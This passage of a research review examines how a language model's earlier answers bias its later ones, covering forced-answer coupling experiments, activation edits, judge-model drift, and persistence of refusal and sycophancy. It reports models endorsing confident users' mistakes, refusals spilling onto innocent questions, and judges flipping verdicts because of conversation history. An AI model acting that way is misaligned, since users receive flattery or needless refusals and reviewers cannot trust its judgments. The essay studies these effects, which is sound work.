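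The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, where the average change was 71 points and every coupling was positive. When asked a question by itself, this very small model hardly ever gave its answer a probability above 90%. Its results look much like the simple copying process that Kang analysed. A model that copied its first answer 71% of the time, and otherwise answered independently of it, would show the same 71-point gap.

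All three base models leaned towards repeating the first answer, with positive coupling in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs. In their instruction-tuned versions, the shares fell to 44%, 52% and 48%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built from one of the same base models, had the lowest share, at 12%. Instruction tuning may therefore weaken or reverse the tendency to repeat, but this evidence comes from only three base models.

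### The system prompt can reverse the result

Armstrong tried two other versions of the experiment on six models. In one, the system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. In the other, the prompt still described it as a survey respondent, but he turned each question into a statement for the model to label True or False.

| Model | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant | Survey respondent, True or False |
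|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 46% | 33% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt raised the share of pairs with positive coupling from 12% to 81%. The other models changed much less, but three of the six had mostly positive couplings when prompted as assistants, compared with one when prompted as survey respondents.

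The figure of 15 models out of 19 therefore describes models that were asked to play a member of the public. Most users don't ask a chat model to do that, so the figure is weak evidence that models in ordinary use tend to contradict their previous answer. It is more relevant to researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

### When opposite answers make sense

A consistent respondent would also show negative coupling on some pairs of questions, because a Yes to one is a reason to say No to the other. Someone who thinks chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The food questions ask whether something is a fruit, a vegetable or a nut, and a Yes to one is a reason to say No to the others. Similarly, a dangerous animal is usually a bad pet.

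The share of positive couplings ranged from 12% to 100% across models. How the questions fit together can't explain this difference, because every model received the same pairs.

The models at both ends of that range must have given some answers that fit together badly. Qwen3-0.6B had positive coupling even where the answers compete, so calling a tomato a fruit made it more likely to call a tomato a vegetable as well. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost certainly had negative coupling between some answers that should go together. Five of the six questions about social groups are favourable, asking whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent and respected, and whether they care about the public good. A good opinion of a group should lead to a Yes on all five. These questions form ten pairs, about 17% of all the pairs in the study, but only 12% of this model's pairs had positive coupling,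 so some of the ten did not.

For the models in the middle, we can't tell how much of the negative coupling is sensible, because Armstrong did not sort the pairs by whether the same answer or opposite answers would fit together better. Sorting them would be a useful next step, since human judges could label the 60 combinations of questions quite quickly.

### The missing comparison with the question alone

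Coupling alone isn't enough to identify the foot-in-the-door pattern, which also depends on how the model answers the question by itself. Even in a pair with negative coupling, a Yes might raise agreement above its standalone level if a No raises it more. Armstrong had the standalone answers but used them only to group pairs by confidence and to check for side effects.

Two question pairs in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* show how much an earlier yes or no can change the next answer. Kang tested the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with a neutral system prompt and recorded its answer to each question when asked first and when asked second.

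In one pair of questions, A and B, the model's probability of saying Yes to B was below 1% when B came first and above 99% when it came after A. Its probability of saying Yes to A was about 62%, and of saying No about 38%, so it must have nearly always said Yes to B after either answer. Agreement with B after a Yes to A was therefore about 98 percentage points higher than when B came first, which meets the definition of the foot-in-the-door pattern. But agreement after a No was almost as high, so the increase had little to do with having agreed to A. Something about A itself caused it, or simply having a question and an answer in the history.

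In the other pair, the shift went in the opposite direction. The questions described two candidates for the same software job, one with a two-year employment gap and one who had changed jobs five times in six years, and asked whether each should get an interview. The probability of a Yes for the frequent job-changer was 56 points lower when the question about the other candidate came first. The whole drop came from cases in which the model had said Yes to the first candidate, as can be calculated from Kang's figures. After such a Yes, the second candidate's chance of a Yes was at least 50 points lower than when the model was asked about that candidate first.

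These are two extreme cases from a model that was nearly certain of most of its answers, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens. They do show that the same model can follow the foot-in-the-door pattern on some questions and its opposite on others.

### The trace an answer leaves inside the model

Because Armstrong used open models, he could look inside them for what connects one answer to the next. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Mathematically, this list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

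Armstrong recorded the internal state at the forced answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other:

direction(q) = state at Yes to q − state at No to q

He calls the result the *commitment direction* of the question. It is the difference that one word makes to the numbers inside the model, which he measured before the model received a second question. The name does not imply that the model has decided to stick to anything.

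The *cosine similarity* of two questions' commitment directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Armstrong found that pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling, which would be 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B and was generally higher in larger models.

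This correlation measures whether pairs with more similar directions tend to have higher couplings, which can simply mean less negative ones. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for example, it was 0.54 even though most of the couplings were negative.

Similar questions might have both similar directions and similar answers, which would make the correlation trivial. Armstrong therefore adjusted for the similarity of the two questions' wording and of the model's internal states just before it answered them. The correlations fell to between 0.27 and 0.68, so question similarity explains only part of the relationship. He also replaced the parameters of 12 models with random numbers, and in 10 of them the correlation's absolute value was below 0.13.

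The prediction worked less well when the model was less sure of its second answer, which is when an earlier answer had more chance of changing the outcome. The average correlation was 0.75 for pairs in which the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked alone, and 0.53 for pairs in which it was less than 90% sure.

*Old Habits Die Hard* found a related pattern over whole conversations. Behaviors such as refusal persisted more when a model's internal states with the behavior were further from its states without it.

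### One direction shared across topics

The commitment directions for different questions are similar. Armstrong averaged them to get one *shared direction* for each model, across questions about chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. He then tested whether the coupling depended on this direction.

Every internal state has a component along the shared direction, just as every place on a map has a position along the north–south line. For the test, Armstrong replaced that component with its average value in ordinary text, so it could no longer differ between the Yes and No conversations. He did this at every token, through a band of layers where later tokens pick up information about the answer. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whether the model was sure or unsure of its second answer. When he removed a randomly chosen direction instead, 75% to 106% of the coupling remained.

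This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the shared direction, but it doesn't show that the direction only links one answer to the next. The edit also changed the internal states for the second question, where the model was computing its new answer. If the direction also carries part of a general leaning towards Yes or No, as Armstrong accepts it does, removing it could weaken the coupling by disturbing the second answer directly. But most models still gave the same answers to questions asked alone after a version of the edit that left the first token untouched, so the edit did not simply stop them from distinguishing Yes from No.

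A narrower edit, made at only the answer token and in one layer, left 16% to 88% of the coupling. To find out why, Armstrong took the No conversation and changed the internal state at the answer token to what it would have been after a Yes. In early layers, this one change reproduced the whole effect of a Yes. In later layers, it had less and less effect because the internal states at the following tokens already contained information about the original answer. In the Qwen models, the effect declined steeply, starting 35% to 65% of the way through the layers. In the other families, it declined more gradually, starting at 15% to 30%.

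### Why the same trace can have opposite effects

An earlier answer can have a positive or negative effect on the next one, even if it leaves much the same kind of trace each time. Armstrong's explanation is that the second question largely determines the trace's effect.

He tested this by adding a fixed amount of the shared direction to the No conversation, which moved the internal state towards what a Yes would produce. He then checked which way the second answer moved. In the base models, it moved towards No for between 0% and 21% of the questions. The figure was 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. How a pair responded to this test predicted its coupling fairly well in 19 of the 20 models he tested this way, but hardly at all in Qwen3-32B. The strength of the first answer's trace along the shared direction predicted little in any model.

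This result also bears on whether the negative couplings are sensible. Suppose the answers came from a population of people with fixed opinions, whom the order of the questions did not affect. The coupling would then be

ln( P(Yes to both) × P(No to both) / [P(Yes to q1, No to q2) × P(No to q1, Yes to q2)] )

Swapping the two questions leaves this unchanged, so the coupling would be the same in either order, and neither position would matter more. Armstrong found that the second question matters much more, which suggests that the models do not work like this. He asked every pair in both orders, so his data could settle the point, but he does not report a comparison of the two orders.

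He also ranked *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by their estimated contribution to the coupling. He then copied the output of the top ten from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. This reproduced the entire coupling in the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 billion parameters or more. Copying the output of ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%. The coupling therefore seems to depend on more heads in larger models, which makes it harder to apply findings about a small model's heads to a large one.

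The heads also help explain the jump from 12% to 81%. In five of the six models that Armstrong tested with both system prompts, mostly the same heads mattered under both. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the heads' contributions under one prompt were negatively correlated with those under the other. Copying the output of the ten heads that mattered most for the survey respondent pushed the assistant's answers in the wrong direction, by 70% of the size of the assistant's coupling. Under both prompts, though, coupling was still higher when the commitment directions were more similar.

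None of this involves pressure from a user, and the internal mechanisms that make models agree with users may be different.

### What removing the effect costs

A direction that affects how a model answers yes-or-no questions could also matter for other tasks, so Armstrong checked for damage in three ways. He measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. He gave the models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He also asked each of his own questions alone to see whether the more likely answer had changed.

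Removing the direction at every token raised perplexity by less than 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by much more in some of the others. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose to more than 15 times its original value, and MMLU accuracy fell by 23 percentage points.

Most of this damage came from editing the first token of the text. Many models put a large share of their attention on that token, whatever it is (this is called an *attention sink*), and some of the numbers in its internal state are extremely large. Armstrong repeated the edit but left the first token unchanged. The last two columns of the table are for this version.

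| Model | Perplexity increase, all tokens edited | Perplexity increase, first token spared | Standalone answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 91% |
| The other 14 | under 9% | under 1% | 78–99% |

Even when the edit skipped the first token, it removed at least 86% of the coupling in every instruction-tuned model. Changes in MMLU accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.3.

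The edit barely changes perplexity and MMLU scores, but it does change the models' answers to standalone questions. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B switched between Yes and No on more than a third of these questions, although there was no earlier answer whose influence needed removing. Even where the answer stayed the same, its log-odds shifted by an average of 0.2 to 5.6, depending on the model. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers, so the edit works reasonably well for most of them. Armstrong presents it as a tool for analysis and advises against using it in a product without testing it on the relevant task.

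He did not test it on tasks where earlier answers should influence later ones. For example, a model that has told a user a mushroom is poisonous should take that into account when the user asks whether to eat it.

### Limits of the study

Armstrong's questions are short, have only two possible answers and appear in a simulated survey, not in conversations with real users. Graded answers, or answers with reasons, could affect later answers differently. He ran the two largest models in a compressed form and did not test how a fixed amount of the shared direction changed their second answers. The newest model in the study dates from July 2025, and all 22 are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning switched off, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model thinks through the second question before it answers.

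The forced answers are another limit. Each question comes first as often as it comes second, so in about two thirds of the pairs, the model would give the same answer to the first question at least 99% of the time if asked it alone. In each of those pairs, one of the two conversations therefore contains an answer the model would almost never give.

Models can be sensitive to whether an earlier answer was their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured instruction-tuned models' certainty about each next token while the models processed their own and other models' replies to the same prompts. The models were more certain when the reply was their own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Part of the difference seems to arise because a token that the model considered unlikely makes it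 less certain about what comes next. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models sometimes identify an inserted answer as not their own, or return to their usual preference without comment.

Surprise could produce coupling between two unrelated questions. Suppose a model gives Yes a high probability on the first question, and a forced No makes all its later answers less certain. If its log-odds of Yes on the second question are normally 6, they might fall to 4 after the No, which gives a coupling of +2. If they are normally −6, they might rise to −4, which gives a coupling of −2. This is a conjecture, but it could be tested with Armstrong's data by separately analyzing the pairs in which the model didn't strongly favor either answer to the first question.

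## Whether a longer run of similar answers pulls harder

Armstrong's conversations contained one earlier answer. A run of nine agreements might influence the tenth answer much more than a single agreement would. The first few might also have all the influence, or a long enough run might make the model more likely to disagree.

### From 5 judgments to 50

In 2026, Sid-Ali Temkit's AMEL study ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") tested models that judge many items in one conversation, as companies use them to review code or moderate comments. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether an online comment was appropriate and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, ranging from clearly good to clearly bad. The study's code and data are in chutapp's public repository, *AMEL*.

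Twelve models judged each item both alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. The earlier answers were 90% Yes, 90% No or evenly split. Temkit wrote them himself, so they were forced answers. He repeated most combinations ten times and collected 84,088 responses in total. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

For each model and item, Temkit compared the model's usual answer when it judged the item alone with its usual answer after each kind and length of history. The two differed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a model that says Yes half the time can easily say it six times in one set of ten and four times in the next. But in about 88% of the comparisons, the model had given the same answer every time when it judged the item alone. Even if chance changed the usual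 answer in half of the other 12%, that would explain only about 6 of the 15 percentage points.

Longer histories did not produce larger shifts. Across all the models, the correlation between the length of the history and the size of the shift was practically zero, and the fitted shift changed by only about 0.2 percentage points between 5 turns and 50. The shortest history had five turns, so the effect could have grown between the first turn and the fifth.

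The flat curve is also less certain for individual models. Temkit measured GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering Yes to the code questions after 5 and 50 turns. The difference was barely significant for mostly-No histories (p = 0.049) and just short of significance for mostly-Yes ones (p = 0.067). With only 21 items, these results are weak evidence that the extra 45 turns have no effect. In the same test on Llama 3.2 3B, the probabilities again shifted after a history, but they did not clearly level off at five turns.

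### An unresolved question of direction

It should be easy to say whether a history full of No answers led to more No answers or fewer. But Temkit's formula and his description of the results disagree. His score for a mostly-No history is

score = P(No, after the history) − P(No, alone)

and for a mostly-Yes history it is the same with Yes in place of No. A positive score means that the model moved towards the majority answer in the history, and a negative one means that it moved away. In an earlier analysis of 11 of the 12 models, mostly-No histories had an average score of −0.107. According to the formula, No became about 11 percentage points less common. Temkit describes the same result as a shift towards No.

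| History | Score | Change in Yes answers, by the formula | Change in Yes answers, by Temkit's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% No | −0.107 | +10.7 points | −10.7 points |
| 90% Yes | +0.049 | +4.9 points | +4.9 points |
| Difference, Yes history minus No history | | −5.8 points | +15.6 points |

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions. By Temkit's description, the models followed the majority. By the formula, any one-sided history made Yes more common, and a run of No answers did so more than a run of Yes answers. (The averages cover slightly different sets of items, so the differences in the last row are approximate.)

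Several of Temkit's other results support the formula. He lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in ten out of ten attempts when it judged them alone. After ten mostly-No turns, it called all five appropriate every time, and each received a score of −1. GPT-4.1 Nano's measured probabilities also fit the formula, because the probability of Yes started at 13% on the code questions and rose after both kinds of history.

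After 50 balanced turns, GPT-4.1 Nano's average score on the code questions was −0.30. That can hardly mean that Yes became 30 points less common, because Yes started at about 13%. The 13% comes from token probabilities and the −0.30 from counted answers, so the starting points might not match exactly, but they would have to be very far apart for a 30-point drop to be possible.

Even so, Temkit presents the shift towards the majority as the main finding, as does the summary that chutapp published with the data. Each record in the released data contains the kind of history and the model's answer, so a simple count of Yes and No answers for each kind of history would show whether answers move towards the majority. Until somebody publishes that count, AMEL is good evidence that a history changes judgments, but not that it moves them in that direction.

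Some findings hold either way. Ten of the 12 models had a statistically significant average score. Nine of those scores were negative, so the tenth model, Qwen3 4B, moved in the opposite direction from the other nine. Mostly-No histories also changed answers about 1.5 times as much as mostly-Yes histories when Temkit compared the size of the shifts item by item.

He then tested whether this difference came from the word "No" or from the idea of rejection. He changed the code question to "Should this code be rejected?", so that Yes became the unfavourable answer, and ran it on two models. The mostly-No histories lost some of their advantage in both models, but 21 items were too few to show a reliable difference.

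### Why a balanced history matters

In the analysis of 11 models, a balanced history changed judgments about as much as a mostly-No history did, with average scores of −0.097 and −0.107 respectively. A balanced history contains no run of similar answers, so much of the shift after a mostly-No history may have little to do with the run of No answers.

To test whether conversation length alone has an effect, Temkit filled 50 earlier turns with simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, and their answers. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano scored −0.05 after these turns and −0.30 after 50 balanced judgments. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.18 and −0.45. So length alone has some effect, at least on Llama, but earlier judgments of similar items have a much larger one.

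This also affects how we interpret another of his experiments, which placed five mostly-No turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout it, with the other 45 turns balanced. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough, wherever they are. But 50 balanced turns produced an average score of about −0.38 in the same two models on the same kind of items. The five turns may therefore have had no effect, which would explain why moving them made so little difference.

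The earlier items, rather than the earlier answers, could be causing the shift. Temkit's histories contain correct judgments, so a mostly-No history about code consists mainly of bad code, and a mostly-Yes history mainly of good code. These histories differ in both the items and the answers, whereas Armstrong's pairs of conversations differed only in the answer. If the formula is right, a mediocre program might look better after a series of terrible ones. To test the effect of the answers separately, an experimenter would need to keep the same programs in the history and change only the answers.

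### When the model is unsure

The history mattered more when a model was unsure about an item. Temkit measured this by how consistently the model answered when it judged the item alone. In the analysis of 11 models, the average shift was 4.1 percentage points for items that always got the same answer. It was 12.7 points for the items with the most mixed answers, roughly those that got between three and seven Yes answers out of ten. The full set of 12 models showed a similar pattern, with standardised effects of 0.15 and 0.36. (These are the average shift divided by how much the shifts vary.)

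Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty and the size of its shift, ignoring direction, but chance would produce some correlation even if the history had no effect. Two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average if the model has a 50% chance of saying Yes each time, but won't differ if it always says Yes. The averages in the previous paragraph are better evidence because they keep the direction of each shift, so random changes up and down tend to cancel out.

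Some of the largest changes, however, occurred on items where the model had seemed certain. GPT-4.1 Nano switched from ten No answers to ten Yes answers on the five comments above. Getting the same answer ten times therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer in a different context. It was also hard for a person to guess which items would leave the models unsure. About 79% of the comparisons on items Temkit had labelled ambiguous involved a model that always gave the same answer when it judged the item alone.

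### Conversations as a chain of two states

Temkit wrote the conversation history for AMEL's main experiment, but he also had three models judge all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, so that their own answers built up. When he put the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of No answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item. The clearly bad items begin at about that position, so the models would have given more No answers towards the end even if they had judged each item alone. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that a longer run of No answers made further ones more likely.

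*Old Habits Die Hard* has a less obvious version of the same problem. It measures how strongly refusals, false answers (hallucinations) and sycophancy persist. The study tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions, with 100 conversations of 20 turns each for every model and question set. The model's own replies formed the history in each conversation.

The researchers treat each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here there are two states: the latest reply either shows the behavior or doesn't. They count how often the model stays in each state and add the two probabilities. The sum is called the *trace*:

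trace = P(behavior, after behavior) + P(no behavior, after no behavior)

Suppose that a model refuses 70% of requests, whatever happened in the previous turn. It then refuses after a refusal 70% of the time and complies after complying 30% of the time, so the trace is exactly 1. The same is true for any other rate. Since the second probability equals 1 − P(behavior, after no behavior), the formula can also be written as

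trace = 1 + P(behavior, after behavior) − P(behavior, after no behavior)

A trace of 1.57 therefore means the behavior is 57 percentage points more common after a reply that showed it than after one that didn't. Like "after Yes minus after No" in the first section, this gap doesn't show what the model would do in a new conversation.

The table gives the averages for the three models. In the first sycophancy set, the user suggests the right answer but says they are usually wrong, and a model counts as sycophantic if it fails to agree clearly. In the second, the user claims expertise and suggests a wrong answer, and a model counts as sycophantic if it agrees. The last column comes from conversations with the questions in random order.

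| Behavior and question set | How often, after the behavior | How often, after no behavior | Trace | Trace, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.12 |
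| Sycophancy, user wrong but sure | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The last row is the closest to a run of agreement. The models endorsed a confident user's mistake 25% of the time if they had just endorsed another one, and 11% if they hadn't. Disagreeing was much more common in both cases.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar results on the four sets the researchers gave them. Their traces were 1.23 and 1.40 when the user was right but unsure, and 1.05 and 0.99 when the user was wrong but sure. The researchers did not test them on refusals because the companies' interfaces filter some requests before the model answers.

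### Similar questions get similar answers

Another possible explanation for the large refusal figures is that neighboring questions were similar. In the main experiment, the researchers followed each question with the most similar one not yet used, so that the conversations would stay on topic, as real ones often do. If one question is about building a weapon and the next is about building a slightly different weapon, a model might refuse both even in separate conversations.

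An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all conversations are about weapons and half are about medicines. A model refuses 95% of the weapons questions and 35% of the medicine questions, and its earlier replies have no influence on its later ones. A conversation is more likely to be about weapons if the model refused in the previous turn, so across all conversations the model refuses 79% of the time after a refusal and 39% after complying. The trace is about 1.40 even though there is no carry-over.

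The random order removes most of this similarity, and the refusal traces fall to 1.09 and 1.04. The researchers conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. That may be true, but the traces would also fall if similar questions had caused most of the persistence. One could check this directly by asking the same questions in the same order, each in a new conversation, and calculating the trace of those answers. Only the amount by which the trace from a single conversation exceeds that figure could be carry-over.

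For their own check, the researchers held the current question fixed, as they did with LLaMA-3.1-Instruct. They cut each set to 200 questions so that the same question would come up in several conversations, then kept only the questions that had followed both a reply with the behavior and a reply without it.

Adding the two probabilities they report for each set gives these traces. (The labels on the two probabilities seem to be swapped when compared with the main results, but this doesn't affect the sum.)

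| Question set | Main experiment, average of three models | Same question, LLaMA only |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| User right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| User wrong but sure | 1.14 | 1.13 |

On Do-Not-Answer, holding the question fixed shrinks the gap from 59 points to 5, so similar questions probably account for much of the apparent persistence in refusals. The effect shrinks less for sycophancy, which still persists at least as much as refusal does.

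The comparison is rough because the second column covers one model and selected questions. If LLaMA always refuses the questions around a given question, that question never follows a compliant reply, so the selection leaves out the most uniform topics, where carry-over might be stronger. On the other hand, the second column doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own reply, since the previous question can still differ. A user who has just asked about explosives may get a more cautious answer to an innocent chemistry question whether or not the model refused the first request. Keeping the previous question the same and forcing the model's answer to it would separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the question.

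### Turns further back

In a simple Markov chain, the next state depends only on the latest one, so earlier turns can influence it only through that latest state. In such a chain, a gap of 0.57 after one turn shrinks to about 0.32 (0.57²) after two and 0.19 (0.57³) after three.

The researchers also checked whether older turns add anything to what the latest one predicts. For two turns, they calculated

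P(behavior, after behavior twice in a row) − P(behavior, after no behavior and then behavior)

and they did the same for three. The latest turn mattered by far the most, but the differences for the second and third turns back were still positive. A run of three refusals was therefore followed by another refusal more often than a run of two was.

This is some evidence that a longer run of similar answers influences the next one more, with each extra turn adding less. However, it comes from the conversations in which neighbouring questions resemble each other. Three refusals in a row are a better sign than two that the conversation is on a topic the model refuses to discuss, so the same pattern could appear even if the earlier replies had no influence. The decline with distance doesn't rule this out, because questions further apart tend to be less alike.

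These results and AMEL's flat curve could both be right if the influence of a run builds up over the first few turns and then levels off. Neither study tests this well, because AMEL has no histories shorter than five turns and *Old Habits Die Hard* doesn't control the earlier answers. A better experiment would give a model one to five forced answers to the same earlier questions, change only whether those answers are Yes or No, and also ask the final question with no earlier turns.

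### Whether the model is trapped

The researchers call the persistence a "geometric trap". They averaged the model's internal state at the first token of each reply, separately for replies with and without the behavior, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false answers. Across all 18 combinations of model and question set, wider angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78).

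The random-order conversations weaken the case for the trap. Their angles stayed about the same, including 69 degrees for LLaMA on SORRY-Bench, but their traces fell close to 1, so a wide angle alone does not keep a model in its earlier behavior. The angle may partly reflect differences in how replies begin, since refusals often start with an apology.

Another measurement supports the same conclusion. When a model switched between showing a behavior and not showing it, its internal state usually turned by less than the full angle, as if it retained part of its earlier state. The turns covered 74% to 94% of the angle for refusals and only 48% to 71% for false answers, even though refusals persisted much more. If the retained state made behaviors persist, refusals should have had the less complete turns. The researchers acknowledge that these results are mixed and that their correlation doesn't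 establish a cause.

### Asking the same question thirty times

Earlier answers can also make a model less likely to repeat itself. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation, where the model could see its previous answers, shuffling the options each time. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose every digit about equally often in the single conversation.

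This is contrast, since having said 7 makes the model more likely to say something else. GPT-4o seems to have evened out how often it gave each digit, rather than choosing at random. Random picks don't depend on earlier ones, and 30 of them usually include some digits several times more often than others.

Vo and colleagues used 36 questions on nine topics, with four versions for each topic: a request for a random choice, a request for a preference, an easy factual question and a hard one. The *B-score* of an answer is the difference

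B-score = P(answer, asked in separate conversations) − P(answer, asked repeatedly in one conversation)

so it is positive when an answer becomes less common in the long conversation. These are GPT-4o's results for the answer it gave most often in separate conversations:

| Question | Separate conversations | One conversation | B-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 29% | 0.48 |
| Preference | 89% | 68% | 0.21 |
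| Hard question | 68% | 39% | 0.29 |

GPT-4o's answers to easy questions hardly changed between the two settings and were almost always correct. AMEL's models also shifted less on items they were sure about. Some of GPT-4o's preferences were stable too. When asked to vote for Trump or Biden in an imaginary election, it chose Biden every time, whether or not it could see its earlier votes. When asked to choose randomly between the same two names, it picked each about half the time in the long conversation.

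These results don't conflict with the persistence reported in *Old Habits Die Hard*, because repeating a question gives the model a reason to change its answer, while moving on to a new question doesn't. A model that has picked 7 five times in a row has plainly not been choosing at random. Someone who repeatedly asks for the 50th decimal digit of pi may seem to be hinting that the earlier answers were wrong.

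Vo and colleagues attribute the changes to the presence of the model's earlier answers in the conversation, since the question stays the same apart from the order of the options. But the conversation also contains the repeated question, which could affect the answers too. Repeating the question but replacing the earlier answers with a placeholder phrase would show how much of the change comes from repetition alone.

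## Telling the pull of the model's own answers from the pull of the user

In a series of related questions, the user's messages build up along with the model's answers. Her messages may reveal what she thinks, bring in arguments or documents, and make the conversation longer. A model may also lean towards Yes or No whatever the question is. Any of these could produce what looks like the foot-in-the-door pattern.

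In the earlier example, a researcher asks four questions about cars and public transport. The model answers Yes to all four and then agrees that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre.

| Possible cause of the last Yes | How it would happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A general lean towards Yes | The model says Yes to most questions worded this way | Reverse half the statements, so that agreeing takes a No |
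| The user's apparent opinion | Her questions make it plain that she dislikes cars | Keep the model's answers the same and change the user's opinion |
| Arguments or reading matter | She pastes in a report on air pollution between questions | Supply the same text with no earlier answers |
| Length | The model agrees more readily after any long conversation | Use unrelated text of the same length |

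### A lean towards Yes or No

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It is well documented in people, and survey researchers put its size at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine tasks based on legal documents in English, German and Polish. He worded each question in several ways, always as a single-turn prompt. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked either whether the model agreed that the first option was right or whether it disagreed.

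Braun expected more agreement in the yes-or-no versions and found less. In English, all five models chose the first option less often when they had to say "Yes" to it. He also counted more "No" answers to "Do you disagree?" in four of the five models, and he concludes that models tend to answer "No" whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The second half of that conclusion depends on a doubtful comparison. A No to "Do you disagree?" means the same as choosing the first option, but Braun compares the number of No answers with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, said No 1,390 times. That is nearly three times as often as it chose the second option (479), but less than half as often as it chose the first (2,915), which is the relevant baseline.

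His published counts allow a more direct test. A model that says Yes to "Do you agree?" 60% of the time should say Yes to "Do you disagree?" 40% of the time. If the two percentages add up to more than 100, the model leans towards Yes, and if they add up to less, it leans towards No. These are the English results, with sums calculated before rounding:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
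|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this test, four of the models lean towards Yes and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The sums for all five are above 100% in Polish too. Braun's data therefore show that the wording matters a great deal, but they are poor evidence of a general lean towards No.

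If the researcher also asks the question alone, a steady lean in either direction does not create a foot-in-the-door pattern, because it affects both results and cancels out in the subtraction. The lean misleads when the researcher has only a run of Yes answers, or when the conversation history strengthens it. The history may have strengthened the lean in Armstrong's study of Qwen3-0.6B, where the model seemed to repeat its previous answer. Reversing half the statements would expose this, because a model that repeats "Yes" will agree both that cities should charge drivers and that they should not.

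### Holding one side of the conversation fixed

Sycophancy is harder to separate from carry-over because, in ordinary conversations, the user's opinion and the model's earlier answers usually point the same way. To pull them apart, an experimenter can write forced answers that sometimes go against the user. These figures for agreement with the charge on drivers are invented:

| | Model's earlier answers: Yes | Model's earlier answers: No |
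|---|---|---|
| User seems to favour the charge | 72% | 60% |
| User seems to oppose it | 52% | 40% |

Changing the model's answers shifts agreement by 12 points, and changing the user's opinion shifts it by 20. Someone who compared only the natural conversations, in which the model had gone along with the user, would see agreement rates of 72% and 40% and might attribute the whole 32-point difference to the earlier answers.

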